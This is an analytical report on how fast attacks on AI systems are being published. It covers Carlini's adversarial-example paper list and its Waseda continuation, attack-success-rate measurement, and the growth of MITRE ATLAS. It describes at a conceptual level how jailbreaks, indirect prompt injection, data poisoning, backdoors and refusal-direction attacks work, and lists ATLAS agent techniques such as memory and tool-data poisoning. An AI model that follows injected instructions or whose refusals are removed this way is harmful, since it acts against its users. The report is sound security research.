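# How fast attacks on AI systems are being published, and whether they are becoming more systematic and more guided by mechanism

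## What counts as an attack technique, as growth and as a mechanism

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. Its early targets were spam filters and worm detectors. Image recognition became the main test bed after 2013, and in recent years attention has shifted to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports more than 11,354 references in the field on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and July 2024. That figure does not settle how fast the number of known attacks is growing, or whether researchers now design attacks from knowledge of how models work. Both answers depend on how "attack technique", "growth" and "mechanism" are defined.

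### The main kinds of attack

The NIST taxonomy separates predictive systems, which classify or forecast, from generative ones, which produce text or images. It then sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen, what the attacker wants to break, and what the attacker controls and knows.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model to make the model produce a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. Changes to an image can be too small for a person to notice. Attackers can also change physical objects, and researchers have fooled classifiers with stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames.

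Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker inserts or modifies training examples to ruin the model or to plant a backdoor, a trigger that causes misbehaviour only when it appears in an input. The first known case, from 2006, targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

Generative models brought two further kinds. A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse, and the person typing it is the attacker. In a prompt injection the user is more often the victim: somebody else has hidden instructions in a web page or document, the model reads it, and the model follows those instructions against the user's wishes. The weakness is that a language model receives data and instructions through one channel, which Vassilev and colleagues compare to the flaw behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases.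 (NIST calls this "indirect" prompt injection and also applies the bare term to some attacks by users themselves. The narrower sense is the useful one here.)

### Access, gradients and activations

A white-box attacker can inspect the model, including its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A black-box attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. NIST uses the term gray-box for anything in between, such as knowing the model's architecture but not its weights.

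An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients. The attacker chooses a number, usually called the loss, that measures how far the model's output is from the one they want. The gradient lists how quickly the loss would change if each part of the input changed slightly. The attacker shifts the input in the direction that lowers the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. This works well on images because pixel brightness varies almost continuously. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words) that can't be changed slightly, so the attacker can only use the gradient to choose which substitutions to try, as Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 jailbreaking method, does.

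White-box access also exposes activations, the numbers each layer of a network computes as it processes an input. Researchers can average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result is the refusal direction, along which the two groups differ. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025), in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models*, trained simple linear classifiers on the activations of small open models. The classifiers distinguished harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy as early as the third layer.

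The distinction between white-box and black-box attacks is less sharp than the names suggest. An attacker can build an adversarial input on an open model and try it on a closed one, where it sometimes works. Researchers call this transfer. An attacker can also estimate a model's gradients by querying it repeatedly, without access to its weights. Against classifiers, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

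### Attack success rate

Nearly every paper on jailbreaks reports an attack success rate, the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

Success rates can be misleading when attacks are allowed different numbers of tries. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked at a published comparison in which a new method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31 on the same model. The new method had 392 tries at each request and succeeded if its best response passed, while GCG had only one try. If each try works independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works on 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392. The counting rule may therefore explain much or all of the gap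 between the two scores.

They also put 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model, without any jailbreak, and sampled 50 answers to each. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier comparison had reached 88% on that model with about 50 tries, under a somewhat different judge. Some of the requests were hardly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

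Judges add errors of their own. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case of two systems with the same true rate, 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates come out at 0.60 and 0.46, because the judge makes different mistakes on each system. A series of papers with climbing success rates is thus weak evidence of stronger attacks, unless the requests, the judge and the number of tries stayed the same.

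### Four meanings of "more attacks"

A count of papers measures research activity. It may include defences, surveys and small variations on known methods, depending on who compiles the list.

The number of distinct attack techniques depends almost entirely on what counts as one technique. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) worked from 67 building blocks for jailbreaks in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI. Valid combinations of these blocks, with their settings, produce more than 100 million variants. There is no agreed answer on whether to count these as 67 techniques or 100 million. Rando, Zhang and colleagues, in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that the field has no clear standard for which inputs to a language model count as valid or novel attacks.

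In a catalogue, the editors decide what counts as a technique. The index to the NIST taxonomy has 23 numbered attack types, compared with those 11,000-odd references, and "model poisoning" takes up three of the numbers because it appears under three headings. Such a list grows when its editors revise it. NIST plans annual updates, but the current edition dates from March 2025. A jump in entries may therefore reflect a new attack, a decision to split an old one, or a backlog of attacks that were waiting to be added.

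Use by real attackers is a separate measure, and there is little evidence on it. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues describe, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using optimisation. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) quotes the same group's summary, "Real attackers don't compute gradients", and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites their finding of no concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade intrusion detection. The lack of evidence is partly due to criminals not publishing their methods. Real use can also surge without any new technique. In the second half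 of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks by people who wore masks, used deepfakes or held up pictures of somebody else.

### Measuring growth

Two counts, N₁ and N₂, taken t years apart, give an annual growth rate r:

r = (N₂ / N₁)^(1/t) − 1

The doubling time follows from asking how many years T it takes for (1 + r)^T to reach 2:

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + r)

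A quantity growing at 10% a year doubles in about 7.3 years, and one growing at 100% a year doubles in one year. These doubling times assume a steady growth rate, which may not last long in a young field. A single total, such as the NIST figure for references, is not enough to calculate a growth rate.

Attack research also sits inside a field that is itself expanding. Its share is the number of attack papers divided by the number of all papers in the field, and since a share is a ratio, the two growth factors divide:

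annual growth of the share = (1 + r of attack papers) / (1 + r of the field) − 1

Suppose researchers publish 400 attack papers in one year and 800 two years later. The annual growth rate r is then √2 − 1, or about 41%, and the doubling time is two years. If the whole field grows from 20,000 papers a year to 40,000 over the same period, attack papers stay at 2% of the field. If it grows to 50,000 instead, their share falls to 1.6% even though their number has doubled. The number of attack papers matters more to a security team that has to keep up with the attacks, while their share is the better measure of whether researchers have turned towards attacking models.

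Papers per year is a safer measure of growth than a running total, which can seem to grow quickly at first and slowly later even when output is constant. For example, a list that gains 100 papers every year grows from 100 to 200 in one year, then takes two more years to reach 400 and another four to reach 800.

### When attack research is systematic

In this report, attack research counts as systematic if it meets three conditions. A program searches for attacks, with little need for human ingenuity at each step. Researchers compare attacks under equal budgets. New methods build on earlier ones, so that researchers can trace an improvement to the change that caused it.

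Work on images came close to this. The goal was plain (make the classifier wrong), the permitted change had a numerical limit, and automated attacks found worse cases than people could. In 2025 Rando and colleagues judged that this trend had reversed with language models, where attacks were "increasingly ad-hoc and human driven" and manual ones still beat automated ones. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), also found that most rely heavily on human-guided strategies. Automation is also a matter of degree. Timm and colleagues let a program combine their building blocks at random, and separately had experts guide the combinations. The experts' set was half the size but produced roughly ten times as many jailbreaks that worked across a whole area of misuse, on the two models where any were found.

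A fair comparison of attacks would give each one the same number of tries and the same amount of computation, but few studies do this. Xu and colleagues measured how many tokens 13 attacks used against one model and found averages from about 890 to about 444,000, a 500-fold difference. Yet 20 of the 28 earlier studies they reviewed evaluated attacks by success rate alone.

The clearest example of attacks building on earlier ones is again in images, where a one-step gradient method led to a version that repeats the step, and then to stronger methods. Building on earlier attacks is harder with closed commercial models, because their developers change them without notice and an old result may no longer be reproducible.

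### When an attack is guided by mechanism

The literature uses "mechanism" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues sort jailbreaks by their "dominant underlying mechanisms", meaning the means of attack, such as using a second language model to write prompts. In the stricter sense, a mechanism is what happens inside the target model. An attack is mechanism-guided if a claim about the model's internals came before the attack, somebody tested that claim by intervention, and the attack works better than a comparable one that ignores the claim.

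It matters whether the explanation came before the attack, because explanations are easy to supply afterwards. Xu and colleagues also compared internal activations for successful and failed jailbreaks, and found that most attacks had their strongest effect in the final layers. The finding is useful, but the attacks already existed and nobody had derived them from it.

Intervention means changing the internal quantity directly and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A classifier that detects harmfulness from a model's activations shows that the information is present, but the model might not use it when it refuses. If removing the refusal direction from the activations stops the refusals, that is much stronger evidence that the model uses that direction to refuse. The comparison with a rival attack then guards against a theory that describes the model correctly but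 contributes nothing to the attack's success.

Attacks can be roughly ordered by what guides them. The least guided use trial and error, in which a person or a program varies the input and keeps what works. Gradients give more direction because they show which small change helps most, but they don't show why it helps. The same gradient procedure runs unaltered on a spam filter, an image classifier or a chatbot, so it can hardly be based on knowledge of how any one of them works.

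The next group of attacks starts from a hypothesis about training. Vassilev and colleagues describe two such hypotheses. The first, competing objectives, is that developers have trained a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones, so an attacker can set those aims against each other. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that safety training covers a narrower range of inputs than general training does, so an attacker can look for requests that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover. An attacker can use either hypothesis to predict which attacks should work, and needs only black-box access to apply it. Neither hypothesis identifies anything inside the model.

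Attacks at the far end target a measured internal mechanism, such as the refusal direction, but even these overlap with the rest. Winninger and colleagues criticise earlier white-box methods for relying on gradients while ignoring the internal causes of success or failure, but their own method still uses a gradient search adapted from GCG. It searches for text that moves the activations out of the region associated with refusal, whereas GCG searches for text that makes a particular opening to the reply more likely.

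## Counting papers with the adversarial-example list

Nicholas Carlini, who was a researcher at Google Brain in 2019, kept the best-known count of attack research, a web page called "(A Complete) List of All Adversarial Example Papers" that covered papers on arXiv. He stopped updating it in September 2025, at 13,697 entries, and a group at Waseda University in Tokyo has continued it with a text classifier. The old list and its continuation don't measure quite the same thing, but together they suggest that the exponential growth of the early years did not last.

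### Growth up to September 2025

Carlini (2018) linked to the list from a reading guide for newcomers, where he called it "unfiltered" and said it had more than 1,000 papers. That suggests he included papers based on their subject, regardless of quality or novelty. Lorenz states a similar rule in *Adversrial Examples (Related Work)*, a parallel list modelled on Carlini's. He includes papers that focus mainly on adversarial examples or use them extensively, and warns that he can't guarantee the list is complete. Under such a rule, a paper on a defence counts the same as a paper on an attack, as does one that runs a ten-year-old attack on a new medical classifier.

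In August 2019 Carlini described a field of over 1,000 papers that was growing by more than one a day. From an assumed start of 1,000 papers, the list grew almost fourteenfold in the next 73 months. On average, it doubled about every 19 months and gained about 174 papers a month.

Those few numbers are enough to test whether growth stayed exponential. Suppose the number of new papers per month started at r₀ in August 2019 and grew at a constant percentage rate. After T months the list would have gained

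N = r₀ (e^(kT) − 1) / k

papers, where k is the growth constant. With N = 12,697 and T = 73, each starting rate r₀ implies one value of k, and from that a final monthly rate of r₀e^(kT). "More than one a day" leaves the starting rate open, so the table tries three values. The last column assumes instead that the monthly rate rose by the same number of papers each month.

| New papers a day, August 2019 | New papers a month by September 2025, exponential growth | New papers a month by September 2025, linear growth |
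|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 525 | about 315 |
| 2 | about 380 | about 285 |
| 3 | about 295 | about 255 |

The Waseda continuation has since found about 244 papers a month, fewer than any figure in the table. Exponential growth must have ended before September 2025, unless the new method misses a large share of the papers Carlini would have listed. The NIST taxonomy's figure for the wider field supports the same conclusion. It works out at about 264 references a month up to July 2024, more than the narrower continuation finds now.

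Two totals aren't enough to tell when growth slowed. They are consistent with either a plateau near 200 papers a month from 2021 onwards or a slow climb that lasted until 2025. Three literature reviews help date the slowdown, though each covers a different part of the field.

*On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022) found 53 papers on attacking or defending the AI in self-driving cars, the earliest from 2017, and described the growth in their number as exponential. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) covers attacks on models that work on tables of data, such as network logs. Publications in this area rose steadily from 2018 to 2021 and then levelled off. The review dates each paper by its first preprint where there is one, so delays in journal publication can't explain the levelling.

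*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) is the broadest of the three. It sorts the works cited in 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, a kind of survey that security conferences publish, into attacks and defences. Both kinds were rare until about 2015. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers from about 2016, and the gap was widest in 2021. Both counts fall after 2022, but Zhang attributes this to citation lag, since surveys take so long to write, review and publish that they miss recent work. The data therefore provide evidence of rapid growth up to about 2021 but little evidence about what followed.

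### How the continuation selects papers

According to Waseda University's announcement, *New pages*, a program collects papers from arXiv and updates the list every week. The group trained a classifier on Carlini's 13,697 entries to select the papers that belong. Waseda University reports using TF-IDF with logistic regression, two simple and old-fashioned techniques.

TF-IDF turns a text into a set of word weights. In its usual form, the weight of a word is

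(times the word appears in this text) × log(number of texts / number of texts that contain the word),

so "the" gets almost nothing and "perturbation" gets a lot. Logistic regression then multiplies each weight by a number it learned in training, adds up the results to get z, and converts z to a score between 0 and 100% with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A paper enters the list if it scores at least 40%. The classifier responds to vocabulary. It has no notion of what a paper contributes, or even of whether the author is attacking a model or protecting one.

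The group reports an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.998 on held-out papers, which they had kept out of the classifier's training. AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen paper that belongs on the list than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. At 0.998, the classifier puts only about two such pairs in a thousand in the wrong order.

That is a very good result, but it doesn't mean that 99.8% of the entries belong on the list. An AUC measures ranking and says nothing about where to put the cut-off. It also ignores how rare the wanted papers are. For a rough idea of that, *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), a test of whether language models can break published defences, started from 612,495 arXiv papers of the previous ten years. A word-based classifier picked out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, or about 1.6%. (The starting figure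 is low for the whole of arXiv, so the crawl probably covered only part of it.)

Suppose a classifier scans 10,000 papers, of which 160 are on the subject. It finds all 160 and wrongly accepts 1% of the rest. That 1% comes to 98 papers, so 38% of the resulting list would be off the subject, and the AUC could still be above 0.99. The real error rate may well be lower than in this example, but it can't be worked out from the AUC.

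Some papers on the list are at best loosely related to adversarial examples. Near the bottom of the August 2026 list, a game-theory paper on allocating defensive resources scored 40%, and a study of processor measurements during Spectre, a hardware attack that has nothing to do with machine learning, scored 46%. The June list includes a paper on catching cheats in online games. Even a high score doesn't guarantee relevance, since a paper on defending the Tor anonymity network against traffic analysis scored 89%, although it does concern fooling a classifier.

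The total also depends a good deal on the 40% cut-off. August has 226 entries at 40%, but would have 171 at 50% and 129 at 60%. Someone with equally good reasons for a stricter cut-off could therefore report little more than half of the 244 papers a month found at 40%. Comparisons between months are safer than the monthly count itself, because the cut-off is the same for every month.

### The year to September 2026

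The classifier selected 2,806 papers between 15 September 2025 and 1 September 2026, about eight a day. Waseda University groups them by the month in their arXiv identifiers.

| Period | Papers |
|---|---|
| 15 September to 31 December 2025 | 800 (about 229 a month) |
| January 2026 | 204 |
| February | 231 |
| March | 248 |
| April | 241 |
| May | 341 |
| June | 295 |
| July | 220 |
| August | 226 |

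The monthly count is flat apart from May and June. If papers arrive independently at an average of 230 a month, chance will usually move the count by about 15 in either direction (the square root of 230), so the differences between January, April and August mean very little. The May count is above the average by more than seven times that margin. This is probably because NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, usually takes submissions in May, and many authors post a preprint at about the same time. By July the count had returned to its winter level.

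It is harder to tell whether 244 papers a month is more than Carlini's list gained in its last twelve months. If the list's monthly additions had levelled off near 200, the rate has since risen by about a fifth, but if they were still rising in 2025, the rate has held steady or fallen. The change of method could explain a difference of that size in either direction.

A cruder comparison covers a longer stretch. The average rose from 174 papers a month in a period centred on late 2022 to 244 a month in a period centred on March 2026. Over those three and a half years, the monthly rate grew by about 10% a year, which would double it in roughly seven years. The running total used to double in 19 months. At 244 papers a month, the two lists combined, now about 16,500 entries, would need more than five and a half years to double again.

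### A flat count in a growing field

The monthly count of papers barely changed over the past year, so growth of 10% in arXiv's computer-science section would have reduced the subject's share of it by 9%, and growth of 20% would have reduced it by 17%. That section has been growing for years, so the share has probably fallen. The 1.6% figure in *AutoAdvExBench* can't confirm this because it is an average over a decade.

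AI-assisted writing makes the count harder to interpret. Language models can speed up drafting, coding and editing, so the same researchers may produce more papers from the same amount of work. If they produce a fifth more, a flat number of papers would represent about a sixth less research than before (1 / 1.2 = 0.83), and some of any growth in the count would come from faster writing.

The continuation does put a loose limit on this effect. Language models improved greatly between September 2025 and August 2026, yet the monthly count ended the period where it began. Either AI assistance added little to this literature over the year, or it offset a decline in something else, such as the number of people working on the subject. The first explanation is simpler, but the list can't exclude the second. The continuation also can't show whether AI assistance had already raised the monthly count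 before September 2025.

If papers are easier to write, researchers might also publish more of them per idea. The list has some possible examples. A paper from April 2026 describes cooperative agents that protect language models against "evolving multi-round attacks". One from August shares six of its authors and has nearly the same title, with "multi-turn" in place of "multi-round". In June, a team of four posted two separate defences against backdoors that become active when somebody compresses a model. Titles can't show whether language models contributed, and academics were splitting their work into several papers long before chatbots existed. The cause hardly matters for a count of attack techniques, because two closely related papers may contain only one new idea.

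### How many of the papers are attacks

The classifier doesn't separate attacks from defences, so we sorted the first fifty titles for August 2026 by hand. Going by the titles alone, we counted 20 attacks, 21 defences, 7 evaluations or analyses, and 2 papers that both attack and defend. Some of the decisions were close. One title says that a family of detectors for AI-generated images is "inherently vulnerable" to adversarial examples, which could describe an attack or an evaluation, and we counted it as an evaluation.

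If 40% of all entries were attacks, the list would be gaining about 100 attack papers a month. Even a random sample of 50 titles would leave an uncertainty of about 14 percentage points either way, and these 50 aren't a random sample because the list is sorted from highest score to lowest.

Other counts of the same split disagree with each other, mostly because of where their compilers looked:

| Source | What it counted | Share of defences |
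|---|---|---|
| *AutoAdvExBench* | arXiv papers possibly about adversarial examples | about 17% |
| Zhang | attacks and defences cited in 16 systematisation papers | 45% |
| August 2026 titles | the fifty highest-scoring entries | 42% |

The low figure in the first row comes from a narrow definition. *AutoAdvExBench* covers only defences against adversarial examples, so it used a language model to reduce the 10,000 candidates to 1,652. A defence against poisoned training data, for example, would not have qualified. The 10,000 candidates also came from a rough first filter and must include many papers on neither attack nor defence.

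The split also varies by research community. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) looked at more than 400 papers from six leading conferences over three years. About 74% of the papers at machine-learning conferences were about defence, compared with 40% at computer-vision conferences. The contrast is sharper in Zhang's sample, where NeurIPS had slightly more defences than attacks, while the vision conference CVPR had more than four attacks per defence. Security conferences and journals together had about two attacks per defence. The vision ratio is probably too high because he counted only papers cited by 16 surveys, one of which, on black-box attacks, cites over thirty attack papers for every defence paper.

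The list might grow because machine-learning researchers are writing more defences, even if the number of attacks isn't increasing. Carlini's total of 13,697 can't be split into attacks and defences without going back to the papers.

Zhang also argues that attack papers are easier to publish than defence papers. An attack needs to succeed only once, under conditions its author chooses, whereas reviewers expect a defence to work across many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Applying a known technique to a new target is often enough for a paper, so each new kind of model can add more papers to the count. The list has many examples. In July 2026, two papers that share several authors described attacks on infrared vision-language models, which answer questions about heat images. One used patterns modelled on warm air currents and the other used patches modelled on QR codes. Both may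 be useful to someone who operates such a system, but they are hardly evidence that researchers have discovered two new ways for models to fail.

Zhang is arguing for more defence research, so he has a reason to stress the imbalance, but his own figures show a moderate one, with 644 attacks to 518 defences, or 1.24 to 1. His point about novelty doesn't depend on that ratio. It gives a reason to expect the number of attack papers to rise with the number of models and products available to attack, even if nobody has a new idea about how to attack them.

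### Where jailbreaks and prompt injections fit

Carlini's list began with papers on small changes to images, years before chatbots were in wide use. A classifier trained on the list might therefore miss attacks on language models, but the August 2026 entries include some. Of the 226 titles that month, 12 contain "jailbreak" and 11 contain "prompt injection", together about 10%. The share concerning language models is higher, because many other entries concern them without using either term, including papers on planting false documents in the databases that chatbots search and on hiding malicious instructions in the add-on "skills" of AI agents.

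The two literatures therefore overlap, but papers from the newer one tend to have lower scores. Only one of those 23 papers is among the fifty highest-scoring entries. Fourteen of them (61%) score below 60%, compared with 41% of the other August papers. In other months of 2026, two papers directly about attacking AI systems only narrowly made the cut-off. A systematic study of how jailbreaks scale scored 42%, and *GPT-Red*, a paper on automated attacks against language models, scored 47%.

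Vocabulary seems to determine a paper's score. *Claudini*, a March 2026 paper on attacking language models whose title includes the phrase "adversarial attack algorithms", scored 98%. Papers with a similar aim that use the newer terms of agents, tools and injections tend to score much lower. Since so many relevant papers score just above 40%, others have very probably scored just below it and been left off the list. The classifier's AUC of 0.998 doesn't rule this out, because it presumably measures performance on the kinds of paper that Carlini had already collected.

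The flat monthly count could thus hide a shift from papers on image classifiers to papers on chatbots and agents, because the list's classifier would detect the decline more reliably than the growth. Zhang's sources describe a similar surge in a related area, membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Research on it surged after the release of the GPT models, and many of the resulting papers used weak methods. A count of jailbreak and prompt-injection papers would need its own search terms, and its early growth rates would look very high, as Carlini's once did, because the starting numbers were close to zero.

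## Counting catalogued techniques in MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The catalogue grew by about half between September 2025 and May 2026, while the monthly number of adversarial-example papers hardly changed. Much of the increase came from well-known computer intrusion steps, such as stealing passwords, applied to AI agents (programs in which a language model uses tools and acts with little supervision).

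### What ATLAS records and how entries get in

ATLAS uses the same layout as ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. A tactic is a goal, such as getting credentials. A technique is a method of reaching that goal, and a sub-technique is a variant of the method. A case study describes a documented attack and lists the techniques used in it, in order.

CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from a security-training site, describes a 2020 exercise at Microsoft. The company's red team, staff who attack its systems to test them, targeted an internal model that allocated cloud resources. They queried the model until they could build a working copy, looked for inputs the copy mishandled, and used those inputs to make the original approve resources it should have denied. Querying the model falls under the tactic AI Model Access, and building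 the copy falls under AI Attack Staging. These two tactics are unique to ATLAS, and its other 14 tactics come from ATT&CK.

Outsiders can propose techniques and case studies to MITRE. According to CyberDefenders, each technique must be supported by published research or a documented incident. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists this requirement among the catalogue's limitations because it excludes foreseeable attacks that nobody has documented. A technique doesn't have to work on a new principle or have been used by a criminal. CyberDefenders describes the case studies as real attacks on real systems, but in the Microsoft example, the company attacked its own system.

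### The series from 2021 to 2026

MITRE launched the ATLAS website in June 2021 with 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). The October release notes show two more case studies and no new techniques (MITRE, 2021). MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives the totals for September 2025, and CyberDefenders gives approximate totals for release 2026.05, which MITRE last modified on 27 May 2026.

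| Date | Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Together | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | v2.0.0 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 13 |
| October 2021 | v2.2.0 | 30 | 17 | 47 | 15 |
| September 2025 | v5.0.0 | 66 | 46 | 112 | 33 |
| November 2025 | v5.1.0 | 84 | 56 | 140 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 2026.05 | about 101 | about 69 | about 170 | 57 |

Sources disagree on the date of the fourth row. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide that cites MITRE's changelog, assigns that row's totals to v5.1.0 of November 2025. LatticeFlow AI's *MITRE / ATLAS* and an overview titled *MITRE ATLAS* assign them to v5.4.0 of February 2026. November is almost certainly right, because Vectra AI names two techniques that v5.4.0 added. The total could have stayed at 84 only if MITRE had removed as many techniques as it added.

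The numbering of the case studies also suggests a November date. MITRE numbers them from zero, so SesameOp, number 0042, is the forty-third. Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, places SesameOp in the first update of 2026. A catalogue with 42 case studies should therefore be older than that update, unless MITRE withdrew a case study in the meantime. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, also recorded a change to MITRE's data repository on 7 November 2025.

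Counts of techniques can also mislead if they include sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, reports 170 techniques where CyberDefenders reports 101, apparently for the same release, since both give 57 case studies. EC-Council must be including sub-techniques. This is an easy mistake because the documentation of MITRE's data file, as Ecosyste.ms copied it in spring 2026, puts techniques and sub-techniques in a single list. With sub-techniques included, ATLAS grew from 140 entries in November to 170 in May, or by 21%. Comparing November's 84 techniques, which exclude sub-techniques, with May's 170 would wrongly suggest that ATLAS had doubled in six months.

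From June 2021 to September 2025 the combined count rose from 47 to 112 in 4.25 years:

r = (112 / 47)^(1/4.25) − 1 ≈ 0.23

That is about 23% a year, or a doubling every 3.4 years. From September 2025 to May 2026, the count rose another 52%. At that pace, it would double in about 13 months.

Both figures are somewhat misleading, because the September 2025 release was itself unusually large. It added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, so the count just before it was probably about 97. Growth up to that point was then nearer 19% a year, with a doubling time of about four years. Counting the entries that MITRE added in each period gives a clearer picture:

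| Period | Entries added | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to August 2025 | about 50 | 1 |
| September to November 2025 | about 43 | 14 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | about 30 | 5 |

MITRE added more entries in nine months than in the previous four years, but over half came in the first three months. At five new entries a month, ATLAS would take almost three years to double again. MITRE now publishes a release every month, so the total has probably passed 170 since May.

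The number of case studies grew even faster than the number of techniques, rising 73% from 33 in September 2025 to 57 in May 2026. This is some evidence that the editors did more than split old entries. It isn't evidence of a surge in real attacks, partly because MITRE was running a project to produce case studies at the time.

### Why so many entries arrived at once

Much of the September 2025 batch came from work with Zenity. MITRE developed the new agent techniques with the company, and Vectra AI credits the collaboration with 14 of them. In the first update of 2026, Zenity contributed to five more techniques and to the SesameOp case study.

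Zenity has a commercial interest in these entries. In its own account, it calls alignment with frameworks such as ATLAS "a procurement signal", meaning that customers look for it when choosing a security product. A company that protects agents also benefits when a respected catalogue lists many attacks on them. The entries may be accurate, but this interest affects whether a topic receives fifteen entries or one.

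Secure AI was a larger effort. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense created the project in 2024 so that its member companies could strengthen ATLAS. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens. They report that the project helped add more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 new case studies, in a phase that ended with the April 2026 updates. They don't say when the phase began. If all 45 techniques and sub-techniques date from September 2025 or later, they make up about three-fifths of those added since then. Zenity may have worked on some of the same entries, so adding the two contributions together could count those entries twice.

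Monthly releases probably made little difference to the count. MITRE had published updates in 18 different months between June 2021 and October 2025, or about one every three months. If entries become ready at random times, they wait on average for half the interval between releases. A monthly schedule would shorten that wait from about six weeks to about two. This would bring forward one month's worth of entries a single time, which at the old pace is one entry. The effect would be larger if MITRE also reviewed proposals faster and cleared a backlog, and its new submission system may have helped it do so.

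The spread of AI agents gave all these contributors more to write about. Eleven of the 15 entries in the September 2025 release have "AI Agent" in their names. MITRE also renamed an existing technique, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation, which didn't change the count.

MITRE also investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). The team mapped the incidents to ATLAS techniques, charted the order of the steps, and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking one chokepoint may help a defender more than blocking several other techniques, although each counts as one entry in the catalogue.

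### New ways to fool a model and ordinary intrusion

An ATLAS entry may describe how an attacker gets a model to misbehave, or a step that the attacker takes before or afterwards. Recent releases contain both kinds:

| Entry | What the attacker does | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | plants content in an agent's memory to influence its later behaviour | fooling a model |
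| AI Agent Clickbait | builds a web page that lures an AI browser into clicking or copying something harmful | fooling a model |
| AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning | leaves malicious content where an agent's tools will pick it up | fooling a model |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | takes passwords or keys from an agent's settings | intrusion |
| Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions | finds out which tools an agent has | intrusion |
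| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | destroys files by means of an agent's tools | intrusion |
| AI Service API | uses an AI company's programming interface as cover for hostile traffic | intrusion |

By this test, 4 of the 15 entries from September 2025 are about fooling a model: context poisoning, its two variants, and a new variant of prompt injection. The other 11 are about finding, stealing or changing things once the attacker has some access. Two of the five techniques that Zenity describes from the first 2026 update are also about fooling a model, which brings the total to 6 out of 20. The classification is based on names and short descriptions, and some cases are debatable. For instance, an attacker who steals data through an agent's tools will often have fooled the agent first, but ATLAS has a separate entry, prompt injection, for that step.

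An ATLAS entry can have little to do with attacking a model. SesameOp, for example, is a backdoor, a program that gives an intruder continued access to a computer. It receives its orders through OpenAI's Assistants API, a legitimate service, so they blend in with normal traffic and the attacker doesn't need to deceive any model. Intruders have long hidden commands in the traffic of popular web services, and SesameOp uses the same method with a service run by an AI company.

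Other entries come even more directly from ordinary intrusion. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that ATLAS added Impersonation and Masquerading in spring 2025, and ATT&CK has techniques with the same names. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) found explicit cross-references in ATLAS for 33 ATT&CK techniques. If each corresponds to a separate ATLAS entry, roughly a fifth of the May 2026 catalogue has a direct counterpart in ATT&CK. The overlap may be larger, since an existing intrusion technique can get a new name when the target is an agent.

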